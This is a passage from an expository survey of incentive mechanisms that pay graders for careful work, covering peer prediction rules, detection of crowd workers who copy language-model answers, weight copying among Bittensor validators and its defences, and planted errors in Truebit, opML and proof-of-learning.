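The theorem sets a high standard for peer prediction, because it requires honest grading to be the best equilibrium for everyone. If the buyer is confident that graders will read if their colleagues do, peer prediction can sustain honest grading without any checks. The extra checks guard against graders settling on a different equilibrium.

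Dasgupta and Ghosh took the opposite view of random checks. They described checking a subset of grades, whether by hand or by inserting tasks with known answers, as very wasteful at the scale needed. They argued that a buyer with a huge number of tasks can verify only a tiny fraction of them, too small to motivate effort. They left out the formal statement behind this claim.

The claim holds only if payments are limited, because a larger payment for each checked match always lowers the minimum check rate. With the match rates used earlier (80% for careful graders and 50% for guessers), a buyer could check 10 of 10,000 submissions by paying about $6,667 for each checked match. But almost every grader would earn nothing, so few would accept the job. Dasgupta and Ghosh are right that checks this rare are impractical.

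The larger disagreement is about what a lazy grader knows. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that a grader who makes no effort tosses a coin, so lazy graders can't agree more often than chance. In that model, a few trusted graders among the reference graders are therefore enough to remove the equilibria in which nobody reads. This result fails if graders can agree on something they can see without reading, such as length. If 1% of reference graders are trusted and everyone else reports length, reading earns about 0.0015 points and reporting length earns 0.495. Raising the scale multiplies both amounts, so reporting length still earns more. About 77% of reference graders would have to be trusted before reading earned more.

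Their assumption is reasonable for an image that a worker can take in at a glance, because the task requires no more effort than that. For essays, computer code or long chatbot answers, Gao and colleagues' assumption is much closer to the truth.

### Paying for what skimmers miss

Spot checks need a trusted grader. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) look for a solution that doesn't need one. Their example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. Someone who knows the answer also knows that most people will say Florida, so paying for agreement gives the expert a reason to hide what they know.

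Kong and Schoenebeck use the expert's extra knowledge to help the buyer. They assume that graders who make more effort know what those who make less effort would say. A student who reads an essay carefully also notices its length and grammar, but one who checks only the grammar doesn't learn whether the argument is sound. The buyer therefore asks each grader for their own evaluation and, optionally, for the verdicts that a quicker look would have produced.

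Payment goes level by level. At each level, graders earn money for how much their reports help to predict a colleague's report, beyond what the reports from lower levels already predict. The buyer sets a separate price for each level:

*pay = sum over levels of (price of level) × (information about a colleague's report at that level, given the cheaper reports)*

In their worked example, half the essays are good and half are well written, and the two traits match in 80% of essays. Length is unrelated to either. Graders always perceive length correctly, but they judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and the quality only 70% of the time. Under the plain chance-corrected rule, reporting quality would score 0.08, writing 0.32 and length 0.50, so graders would earn the least for judging quality, the hardest of the three tasks.

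Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the information from each level as mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

| What the grader does | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the essay | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |
| Checks length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
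| Checks length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |

If the buyer pays a single price for all information, a grader who checks only length and writing earns about 99% as much as one who reads. But the reader provides 2.8 times as much information in the last level. The buyer can therefore reward reading by paying almost nothing for length, 0.56 for writing and 424 for quality. The reader then earns 5 and the other grader earns 1.86.

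In the example, two of the ten graders can read an essay at a cost of 5 or check only its writing at a cost of 2. At these prices, they break even if they read and lose if they check only the writing. Reading would cost each of the other eight 10, so they do nothing. The buyer needs at least two graders who find it worthwhile to read, because each has to be compared with another.

With only a few submissions per grader, the buyer can't estimate mutual information. A simpler version uses the chance-corrected rule but compares only submissions that received the same report on the easier feature. For instance, the buyer would score agreement on quality among essays that all have clean grammar. Anyone who reports grammar in place of quality then gives all these essays the same grade and scores zero.

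Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under this simpler version, honest reporting is best for a grader if the other graders are honest, and effort is worthwhile if the others make an effort too. The buyer has to know beforehand which signals take little effort to obtain and how they are ordered. Another version estimates this from the reports and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but its proof requires an unlimited number of submissions. Doing the work still isn't a dominant strategy, because a grader who does nothing and reports nothing counts as honest, and reading is worthwhile only if someone else reads.

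The scheme also fails if graders agree on a feature that careful readers don't notice. Kong and Schoenebeck's example is the third letter of the third word.

Noise in the low-effort reports causes another problem, even when the buyer knows which signal to control for. Suppose everyone in the essay example reports their verdict on the writing as their verdict on quality, and the buyer groups the essays by a third grader's opinion of the writing. That opinion is wrong 10% of the time, so each group still contains both good and bad writing, and the other graders can still agree on which is which. Grouping reduces the advantage of skimming but doesn't remove it. The graders score about 0.115, compared with 0.062 if everyone had read the essays and reported quality.

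Kong and Schoenebeck did not test their rules on people. They suggest a practical version with two levels, in which some graders get only 15 seconds per submission and the buyer pays the other graders for information beyond those quick grades. They add that software could supply the quick grades.

### Graders who outsource to AI

A language model's answer is an unusually convenient low-effort signal. It takes seconds to get and exists for almost any submission, and graders who use the same model will often report the same thing without coordinating. It also tends to be related to quality, so graders who report it can earn money even when most others are reading the submissions.

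*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of online workers in a test used a language model to summarise texts. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

More recent figures vary with the method. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 people who took part in three studies between May and July 2025 on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. About 9% submitted text they had evidently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. The method would miss anyone who retyped an AI answer by hand, so the true rate of AI use may be higher, but it also counts text from sources other than AI.

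The same 9% outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so they would have earned more from a performance bonus than the people who did their own work.

Surveys give higher numbers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, run from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. This figure counts researchers who noticed any such answers, so it doesn't measure how many answers were AI-generated. It was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed AI-generated answers. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill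 in parts of it.

All these figures are for written answers. Grades may be easier to outsource, and they are certainly harder to investigate, because the researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and very fast completion, and a numerical grade has no writing style to examine.

Nobody seems to have measured how the payment rule affects the rate of AI use. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered for 2026 by researchers at Columbia University and UIUC, is designed to test how pay and performance bonuses change survey workers' use of AI. The registration lists the trial as in development.

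### Scoring the agreement that AI answers don't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for outsourcing in the pattern of grades instead of in text. Their rule adapts correlated agreement, the version of the chance-corrected rule that also credits near misses:

1. The buyer asks a language model to grade the submissions and sorts them into groups by its answer, *k*.
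2. Within each group, the buyer finds the pairs of grades that occur together more often than chance would produce, meaning those for which *P(i, j | k) − P(i | k)P(j | k)* is positive.
3. A grader gains a point if their report and a peer's report on the same submission form such a pair. They lose a point if their report and the peer's report on another submission from the same group do.

A grader who copies answers identical to the buyer's sample gives the same report throughout each group and scores zero. If the AI's answers are unrelated to quality, as with length, careful graders keep their full 0.1512 points because each group still contains the same mixture of good and bad work, while the copiers' score falls from 0.5 to zero.

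A model can give different answers to the same question, and graders may use a different model from the buyer's. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way a grader can combine their own judgement with an AI answer, up to a small error. It requires the buyer's sample to account for almost all of the connection between graders' AI answers and quality, and between one grader's AI answers and another's.

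The weaker guarantee covers graders who, on each submission, report either what they found by reading it or something that ignores what they found. It requires only that, after controlling for the buyer's sample, two careful graders agree with each other more than two AI users do, and more than a careful grader and an AI user do.

They tested these requirements on two sets of human judgements. One had 3,459 social media comments on political news, and five workers had labelled each comment as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with two ordinary workers and two experts choosing the better answer in each pair. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged the same items three times each.

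The stronger requirement generally failed because separate answers from the same model remained related even after controlling for a third answer from that model. The weaker requirement held almost everywhere, as long as the buyer sampled the model the graders were using. On hatefulness, for example, the remaining agreement was 0.165 between two people and 0.029 between two sets of GPT-4 answers.

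The one exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where the figures were 0.225 for people and 0.256 for GPT-4. If all graders used GPT-4, they would score higher than if they all did the work themselves, even before counting the time saved. This is the problem of noisy low-effort reports again, here in the kind of judgement that AI companies pay people to make.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the rule detects cheats. They replaced some of the human workers with simulated cheats who copied a language model, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. The share of each kind varied between zero and 20%. The table gives the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheat when the AI copiers used GPT-4. A coin toss would give 0.5. The figures in brackets mark the worst tenth of the simulated crowds.

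| Judgement | Ordinary correlated agreement | Controlling for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The improvement is small for the comments and large for the chatbot answers. The rule could do well on the chatbot answers despite the GPT-4 exception because AI copiers were a minority, so their reference graders were mostly people. This is good evidence that the rule can help a buyer find a few copiers in a mostly honest crowd, but it doesn't show that paying people by this score would stop a whole crowd from switching to AI.

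A score of 0.85 also leaves many mistakes, and some real workers scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues had to treat all the original labels as honest, so a few of these workers may have been cheating too. Older statistical methods sometimes did better when few workers copied from AI, or when the copiers all used different models.

The buyer doesn't have to run the model on every item. Sampling half the items was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested, and a fifth was sometimes enough. A buyer who doesn't know which model graders use can calculate the score for each of several models and use the lowest.

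A grader can still beat the rule by doing the work and then combining their own answer with an AI's, for example by reporting "bad" only when both answers are "bad". In one constructed case, this raises the grader's score from 0.56 to 0.64. Few people who cheat out of laziness would do this, because it saves no effort, but when someone does, the buyer gets a distorted grade instead of the grader's own judgement.

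More accurate AI creates a bigger difficulty. When a careful grader and the model agree because both are right, the rule treats that agreement as something the grader could have copied. If 70% of the work is good, graders are 80% accurate and their mistakes are independent of the model's, the reward for reading shrinks as follows:

| Accuracy of the AI sample | Careful grader's average score | Scale at which reading breaks even |
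|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1512 | $13.23 |
| 90% | 0.0606 | about $33 |
| 99% | 0.0071 | about $283 |

Yin and colleagues found the same kind of collapse when workers check AI suggestions against trusted grades. The five models used in Zhang and colleagues' tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and graders can now use much stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues intend their rule for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard. On other tasks, once AI grades are more accurate than human ones, the buyer would be paying for leftover agreement that may consist largely of mistakes people share.

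## Copying other graders' published scores

On networks that publish grades, graders can copy each other's scores as easily as they can copy an AI's answer, and a payment rule based on agreement can pay more for a copy than for original work. The best-documented case is Bittensor, a network that pays tokens to AI providers, called miners, and to the graders who score them, called validators. It is divided into subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), there were 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. In each subnet, 41% of new tokens go to miners, 41% to graders and 18% to the subnet's owner.

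The protocol acts as the buyer, but it receives only the graders' scores, not the miners' work. It combines the scores using a procedure called Yuma Consensus.

### How Yuma Consensus pays graders

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a documentation page dated August 2026, sets out the calculation. A round lasts about 72 minutes, and in each one:

1. Each grader divides 100% among the miners according to the quality of their work.
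2. For each miner, the protocol finds the highest score that graders with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. This benchmark is a median weighted by stake.
3. The protocol clips any score above the benchmark, which means cutting it down to the benchmark.
4. Miners share their tokens in proportion to the clipped scores they received, weighted by the graders' stakes.
5. Each grader acquires a bond to each miner, equal to the grader's share of that miner's stake-weighted score. The protocol smooths the bonds over time: *new bond = α × this round's bond + (1 − α) × old bond*.
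6. A grader's share of the graders' tokens is the sum, over all miners, of the bond times the miner's share of pay.

The smoothing lets a grader who backs a good miner early build up a bond before others do. A setting determines how much clipping also reduces the grader's bond. The example below assumes the full reduction, as in the version that Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, described in 2024.

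Suppose three graders have equal stakes and share $280 per round for scoring two miners, X and Y. A and B evaluate the miners' work, at a cost of $20 each, and err in opposite directions. C does no work and submits the last published benchmark, which was 60% for X and 40% for Y. All three have given the same scores for long enough that the bonds have settled:

| Grader | Score for X | Score for Y | Left after clipping | Pay | Pay minus cost |
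|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 60% + 30% = 90% | $90 | $70 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% + 40% = 90% | $90 | $70 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 60% + 40% = 100% | $100 | $100 |

The benchmark is again 60% for X and 40% for Y, because two of the three graders gave X at least 60% and two gave Y at least 40%. The clipped scores add up to 170 points for X and 110 for Y, so X receives 61% of the miners' tokens. A has bonds of 60/170 in X and 30/110 in Y. Weighted by the miners' pay, these bonds give A 32.1% of the pool, or $90.

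When bonds have settled, the steps reduce to a simple formula:

*grader's share of pay = stake × total score left after clipping ÷ the sum of the same product over all graders*

A grader's pay per unit of stake therefore depends only on how much of their score lies above the benchmark. The formula does not include the miners' true quality or the grader's effort.

### Why a copy earns more

Opentensor has acknowledged the problem since at least 2024. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a poster by Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024), includes a proposition that, as printed, has a grader's pay per unit of stake rising with the distance between their scores and the benchmark, but the graph beside it and the rest of the argument show it falling. Opentensor's longer working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), correctly states that if other graders' scores are fixed, raising a score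 towards the benchmark never lowers a grader's pay, and that clipping removes anything above the benchmark.

Honest graders lose money to clipping whenever they disagree with the benchmark, even if they are right, while a copier who submits the benchmark loses nothing. In the example, C earns $10 more than A or B by matching the benchmark and saves another $20 by not doing the work.

Large copiers could use current scores instead of the previous round's benchmark. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many of them waited for the other graders' scores to appear, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted that. They earned more per unit of stake than any single honest grader.

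Higher returns also attract more stake. Token holders who don't want to grade can delegate their stake to a grader, who keeps a share of the earnings (18% by default in 2024). People who choose a grader by returns will tend to choose a copier. *Weight Copying*, by Taostats, a company that publishes Bittensor data, gives another reason to copy. On some subnets, miners ignore requests from graders with little stake, so a new grader may have to copy until it has attracted enough stake to grade for itself.

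### What copiers do to accuracy

A few copiers do little damage, since the benchmark still follows the working graders' scores. But copiers all submit the old benchmark as their score, so the median stays there unless enough of the remaining stake falls on one side of it. If copiers hold a share *c* of the stake, the benchmark stays the same as long as its old value falls within the middle *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) of the working graders' scores.

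Suppose the working graders' scores for a miner follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

| Copiers' share of stake | The old benchmark survives within | Error that can persist |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | the middle 25% of working scores | 3 points |
| 30% | the middle 43% | 6 points |
| 40% | the middle 67% | 10 points |
| More than 50% | any range | no limit |

Once copiers hold more than half the stake, the benchmark stops changing. Even if the remaining graders find that a miner has stopped working, the protocol will keep paying it.

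The same arithmetic makes manipulation easier. Stopping a miner's benchmark from rising takes about half of the stake when there are no copiers, but just over 10% when copiers hold 40% of it. Mentat Minds' *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, a commentary that shares its title with Opentensor's paper, argues informally that one working grader with unusual scores can skew the result much more when many others are copying. *Proof-of-Weights*, by Inference Labs, a company that runs a subnet, notes that copiers also repeat any errors or malicious scores, because they don't see the miners' work themselves.

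The published guarantee for Yuma Consensus covers score inflation, not copying. In Bittensor's developer documentation, *Yuma Consensus* describes simulations of a group of graders who inflate their own miners' scores. Honest graders keep their share of the stake if they start with a majority and the honest miners produce enough of the value. Copiers don't inflate scores, so they escape the penalty designed for such groups.

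### Sealing scores until they are out of date

Opentensor's main defence is commit–reveal, the sealed reporting described earlier, with a delay long enough that the scores are out of date when they are revealed. In the first version, graders revealed their own scores, so they could wait for others to go first and then withhold theirs if revealing them would lower their pay. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the current version, in which the protocol encrypts the scores with a time lock. An outside network called Drand publishes the key on schedule, and the scores are then revealed automatically.

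A copier can now use only an old benchmark. Suppose C is one of many graders and too small to affect the others' pay or the benchmark. Honest graders overshoot the benchmark by an average of *e*, evaluation costs *K*, and a perfect match earns *v*. If the benchmark has shifted by an average of *m* since the scores that C copies, copying pays less than honest grading when

*m > e + K ÷ v*

In the example, *e* is 10 points and *K* ÷ *v* is $20 ÷ $100, or 20 points, so the average shift has to exceed 30 points. X's benchmark would have to rise from 60% to above 90%, or fall below 30%, within the delay.

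If quality changes rarely, *m* is small because the copier's scores are nearly always up to date. Suppose the benchmark shifts by 50 points once a week. With a delay of one round, the copied scores are wrong in one round out of 140, and the average shift is 0.36 points. A delay of a full day raises the average to about 7 points, still less than honest graders lose through ordinary disagreement. Smoothing the bonds spreads a copier's loss over later rounds but doesn't make it much larger.

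*Weight Copying in Bittensor* offers a proof that sealing can make copying worse than honest work, but it assumes conditions that are unusually favourable to sealing. All honest graders see the same thing, so *e* is zero. The miners' quality is redrawn by a coin toss each round, so old scores are wrong half the time. If a wrong report costs the copier *ε*, copying loses *ε*/2 per round on average, and honest work is better if it costs less than *ε*/2. The printed condition compares the best possible pay in the two states, but the argument needs the loss from using one state's scores in the other. With that correction, the reasoning holds for a single round. The paper leaves longer periods as an open problem.

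Bittensor's August 2026 documentation says that commit–reveal makes copying impossible, but adds that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if miners' rankings are too static. It advises subnet owners to design tasks that demand continuous improvement from miners. This advice is awkward for a buyer who needs a stable service, because copying is safe when good miners stay good.

With longer delays, new miners can also lose their place before their work is counted. The protocol won't remove them for poor performance during a protected period, but that period can end while their scores are still sealed. Owners who lengthen the delay therefore have to extend the protection too.

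Sealing also works only if copiers hold a minority of the stake. If they hold more than half and all submit the same old benchmark, it becomes the current benchmark. The copiers then match it perfectly, and the graders who did the work lose pay for disagreeing with it, however long the delay.

### Opentensor's simulations

Opentensor took about two days of scores and stakes from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake to each subnet. It then compared the copier's pay per unit of stake with the median grader's, for delays of up to about a day.

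In 20 of the 30 subnets, at least one of the delays Opentensor tried brought the copier's pay below the median. In the other ten, none did. A delay of one round, the current default, was enough in only five of the 20, and nine needed more than ten hours. The poster, which uses the same data, reports that sealing reduced the copier's relative pay by between 0% and 11%, depending on the subnet.

A copier whose pay falls below the median may still have reason to continue. A copier who stops can delegate their stake to an honest grader and keep 82% of the return, so copying pays more until its relative pay drops below 0.82. Relative pay didn't fall that low in any of the 30 subnets, and Opentensor concluded that copiers would probably remain. The comparison also leaves out the cost of evaluation. A copier earning 95% as much as an honest grader still comes out ahead if evaluation costs the honest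 grader more than 5% of its pay.

These figures come from replaying old scores. They can't show how real copiers would adapt, or what happens when many people copy at once.

### Adjusting the bonds

Opentensor's second defence, called liquid alpha, changes how fast bonds build up. In the 2024 version, bonds to poorly rated miners adjust faster than bonds to highly rated ones. A grader who notices early that a miner has improved can build a bond quickly while the miner's rating is still low. A copier, who acts after the delay, builds a bond more slowly because the rating has already risen.

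*Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), another Opentensor working paper, tests this in a simulation with three graders, four miners and a delay of five rounds. When one miner's score jumped by 50 points, the adjustment cut the copier's share of pay at round five from 0.0071 to 0.0053, a drop of about a quarter (the paper gives 33%). When the jump was 10 points, the cut was only 6%, and from the eighth round on the adjustment helped the copier.

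The simulation also assumes that bonds normally move 90% of the way to their new value each round. Bittensor's developer documentation gives a typical figure of 10%, so the results may not apply to the live network.

On three days of real data, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying unprofitable in eight subnets, in one case from 15 rounds to seven. Opentensor picked the best setting for each subnet using the same data and left out the subnets where neither defence was strong enough, which makes the result look better than it is.

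The rule has since changed. Bittensor's *alpha_low* gives the current formula, under which every pairing of a grader and a miner has its own speed:

*α = lowest rate + S(deviation from the benchmark) × (highest rate − lowest rate)*

*S* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Scores that match the benchmark get the slowest rate, and scores that depart most from it get the fastest. The full version is part of Yuma Consensus 3, which also fixes a fault in its predecessor that could freeze old bonds for months and lock out newer graders. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes the upgrade as live but optional for each subnet. The documentation recommends a newer form of liquid alpha for subnets where scores change only about once a week, but gives no figures for how well it works there.

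### When nobody knows the true quality

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* recommends sealing for tasks where the truth eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasting. For images or text summaries, where it may never be known, the paper proposes peer prediction. It outlines the original 2005 rule and the chance-corrected rule of Shnayder and colleagues, but tests neither.

Chance correction alone wouldn't stop copying. Published scores are another low-effort signal, and usually a better one than length because they are related to quality. The buyer would also have to seal the scores, and old scores would still be useful to copiers whenever quality changed slowly. According to the paper, peer prediction rules usually let the buyer set any reward, whereas Bittensor's graders divide a fixed pool.

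Inference Labs proposes to check the work directly by having each grader attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. The grader's public key would be part of the calculation, so nobody could reuse another grader's proof. In the company's simulation, a copier had a significant advantage without the scheme, but with a 40% penalty for submitting no valid proof, it would have done better by delegating its stake.

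The scheme needs changes to Bittensor's blockchain. A proof of this kind shows that the grader ran the subnet's scoring formula, but doesn't show whether the formula measures quality. Inference Labs also suggests that graders could save resources by copying scores that someone else has already proved. That would be reasonable for a buyer who needed only one correct calculation, but not for a buyer who was paying for several independent judgements.

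### What outsiders found

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. They work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI platform. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. These figures include miners, who need little stake, but stake was also concentrated among graders, the top 1% of whom held a median of 66%.

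Copying makes the accuracy problem more urgent. The share of stake that copiers hold matters more than their number, and in many subnets a few large graders could freeze the benchmark by copying.

Lui and Sun also found that graders' rewards had a correlation of between about 0.80 and 0.95 with stake, and about 0.50 with performance. They conclude that rewards are badly aligned with quality. The data don't quite support this for graders, because the performance measure is the total score left after clipping, which is highest for a perfect copier. Tying pay more closely to this measure, which Lui and Sun recommend partly to discourage copying, could easily encourage it. The high correlation with stake is also unsurprising, since the payment formula multiplies by stake.

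For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. The performance measure is also based on graders' agreement, so it can't show whether the best AI earned the most.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of copying before and after the defences were introduced. In The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, the staking company TrustedStake says the difference in returns between copiers and other graders is "now negligible", and credits the protocol's defences as well as its own software. The company gives no data and was advertising a service that avoids copiers. Even if returns were equal, copying would still be more profitable, because copiers don't pay for evaluation.

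According to the same article, commit–reveal would become the default for new subnets, but in the August 2026 documentation it is still off unless the subnet's owner turns it on.

### What sealing leaves open

A time lock hides scores from the public, but a grader knows its own scores and can send them to anyone before sealing them. If four graders share one $20 evaluation, each pays $5 and all four submit fresh scores, so no delay hurts them. Their submissions look like those of four careful graders who agree. If together they hold more than half the stake, they also set the benchmark, including any mistakes in their shared evaluation.

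One operator can do this alone by running several graders under different names. Splitting stake doesn't raise the operator's pay under Yuma Consensus, since both pay and the benchmark depend on total stake. But anyone who counts the graders will overestimate how many independent judgements went into the score. Lui and Sun suggest capping each stake at the 88th percentile to limit the influence of the largest ones. This cap would give large holders a reason to split their stake among several wallets, unless the network could tell who owned them.

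Graders can also be lazy without copying or communicating, because sealing scores removes only one low-effort signal, the published scores. If each grader privately ranks miners by response speed, which takes almost no effort to measure, the sealed scores are fresh and nearly identical, and every grader gets close to full pay.

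## Planting known errors when almost all work is good

When nearly all work is good, it is hard for payment rules to distinguish a careful grader from one who always reports "good" without checking. If checking is what keeps the work good, this can create a cycle. When graders check carefully, workers gain nothing by cheating, so they stop. The graders then find nothing wrong and stop checking to save effort, so workers can gain by cheating again. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma.

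They were studying networks in which computers called miners race to add the next block to the ledger. Miners are also supposed to check each other's blocks without pay, and those that do lose time in the race. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily derailed the Bitcoin network. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, examined the same problem in Ethereum, whose miners also earned nothing for checking. (Ethereum has since replaced miners with the paid validators described earlier.)

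### Why payment alone can't solve it

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, turn the dilemma into a theorem with three conditions:

- Graders can report only "success" or "fail".
- Honest work always passes an honest check.
- Checking costs something.

Under these conditions, no payment rule has an equilibrium in which all workers and graders are always honest. If they were, a grader who checked the work would always report "success". A grader could earn the same pay with less effort by reporting "success" without checking, however large the payment, so honest checking would not be an equilibrium.

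The second condition suits computations, where an honest worker gets exactly the right result, but not essays or chatbot answers, which contain mistakes even when nobody cheats. Careful graders of such work always have mistakes to find, but these may be too rare to make the search worth the effort.

### The price of rare errors

Suppose a check costs $2 and the buyer pays graders only when they find a faulty submission. The reward then has to be at least

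*cost of a check ÷ share of submissions that are faulty*

If one submission in 1,000 is faulty, the reward must be $2,000 to make checking worthwhile for graders. If one in 100,000 is faulty, it must be $200,000, and the required reward grows without limit as the fault rate approaches zero. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed reward, graders do best by checking nothing once the fault rate is low enough.

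The buyer can get around this by planting errors. If 5% of submissions contain a planted error, the reward falls to $40 and stays there even if natural errors vanish. Graders can't tell in advance which errors are planted, so paying only for those is enough to make them check everything.

A careful grader earns an average of $2 per submission with or without planting, but planting makes those earnings much more predictable. Over 100 submissions, a careful grader has about a 90% chance of earning nothing under the $2,000 reward, but only a 0.6% chance under the $40 one. However, the buyer has to pay people to read submissions whose faults it already knows. To make planted submissions 5% of the total, a buyer with 10,000 real ones has to add 526, which costs about $1,050 more.

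The saving is larger when graders earn money for every correct answer, as in Yin and colleagues' model of workers who check AI suggestions. In the earlier example, planting enough wrong suggestions to raise their share from 1% to 10% cuts the payment per correct answer from $200 to $20. Since a careful worker gets nearly every answer right, the total payment falls in about the same proportion. Planted errors also strengthen chance-corrected scores, which are weak when most work is good.

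The buyer also has to penalise false alarms. A grader who calls everything faulty would find every planted error and collect $2 per submission without doing any work. A fine of just over $2.10 per false alarm makes this unprofitable.

### Truebit's forced errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations that are too large for Ethereum to run itself. One worker does each computation, and anyone who has posted a deposit can check the result and challenge it. A challenge starts a procedure that narrows the dispute to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum's computers then run. Ethereum therefore serves as a trusted referee, but only when someone challenges a result.

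Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying people to check results, but this gives them no reason to check properly. They also considered paying only for errors found, but nobody will look for errors without expecting to find some. Truebit therefore pays for errors and makes sure that they exist, by forcing the worker to submit a wrong answer in about one task out of 1,000:

1. The worker prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and publishes a hash of each.
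2. The next Ethereum block supplies a random number. Together with a secret number that the worker committed to earlier, it determines whether this task has a forced error.
3. The worker names one of the two hashes as the answer. Nobody else knows whether it is the wrong one.
4. Graders do the computation themselves and decide whether to challenge.
5. If there is a challenge, the worker reveals the secret number. If the error was forced, the challengers win a jackpot and the buyer still gets the correct answer.

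A task that costs $2 to check needs a jackpot of at least $2,000. Truebit limits each jackpot to a third of its prize fund, so the fund has to hold at least $6,000. Buyers pay into the fund through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. At those rates, the tax on a $2 task would be $10 to $100.

Each of *k* challengers gets the jackpot divided by 2 to the power of *k* − 1. Two challengers get half each and three get a quarter each, so someone who challenges under three names collects less in total than under one. An attacker could exploit this rule by challenging a forced error 100 times. This makes the jackpot nearly worthless and may drive other graders away before the attacker submits a false result. To counter this, the designers have graders pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest graders per task, a false result has less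 than a 1% chance of escaping all of them.

The worker also knows when an error is forced and can claim the jackpot under another name. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect workers to do this. An honest grader who finds the same error then gets only half the jackpot, so the jackpot in the example has to be $4,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel". *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors and jackpots with a system in which several workers each prove that they did the computation independently.

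### Occasional cheating in opML

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar dispute procedure for running AI models. It first works out what happens when nobody plants errors. Running the model costs *C*. A worker who submits a false result gains *B* if it goes unnoticed and loses a stake of *S* if a grader exposes it. The grader earns *R* for exposing a false result and loses *L* for missing one.

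In this game, neither side can settle on always being honest or always being lazy. In equilibrium both act at random:

*chance that the worker cheats = C ÷ (R + L)*

*chance that the grader checks = (B + C) ÷ (B + S)*

Suppose *C* is $2, *R* is $95, *L* is $5, *B* is $10 and *S* is $110. The worker then cheats 2% of the time and the grader checks 10% of the time, so 1.8% of all results are false and go unchallenged. If the worker cheated any less often, the grader would stop checking.

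Doubling the worker's stake does not reduce cheating unless the grader's reward rises too. The grader responds to the larger stake by checking only about 5% of results, and the worker still cheats 2% of the time. A larger reward for the grader reduces cheating, but no finite reward eliminates it.

Conway and colleagues then add an attention challenge. Before the worker publishes the result, each grader computes a hash of the result together with their address on the network. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the grader has to respond. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether they need to. If 5% of results require a response, a fine of more than $40 for missing one makes checking every result worthwhile, even if nobody cheats.

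The theorem doesn't apply here because graders report more than "success" or "fail". *It Takes Two* says that opML's only equilibrium has some cheating and some laziness, but that is true only without the attention challenge.

Graders can get around the challenge if one of them does the computation and tells the others the result, which is all they need to compute their own hashes. The challenge also requires a result that every careful grader can reproduce exactly, which rules out most judgements of quality.

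### Harmless flags in AI training

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* deals with graders who check whether a worker really trained an AI model. The worker divides the training into stages, say 1,000, and publishes a hash of the model after each one. The protocol fixes the random numbers used in training, so a grader can repeat any stage and get exactly the same result. Graders repeat a random sample of 50 stages instead of the whole run.

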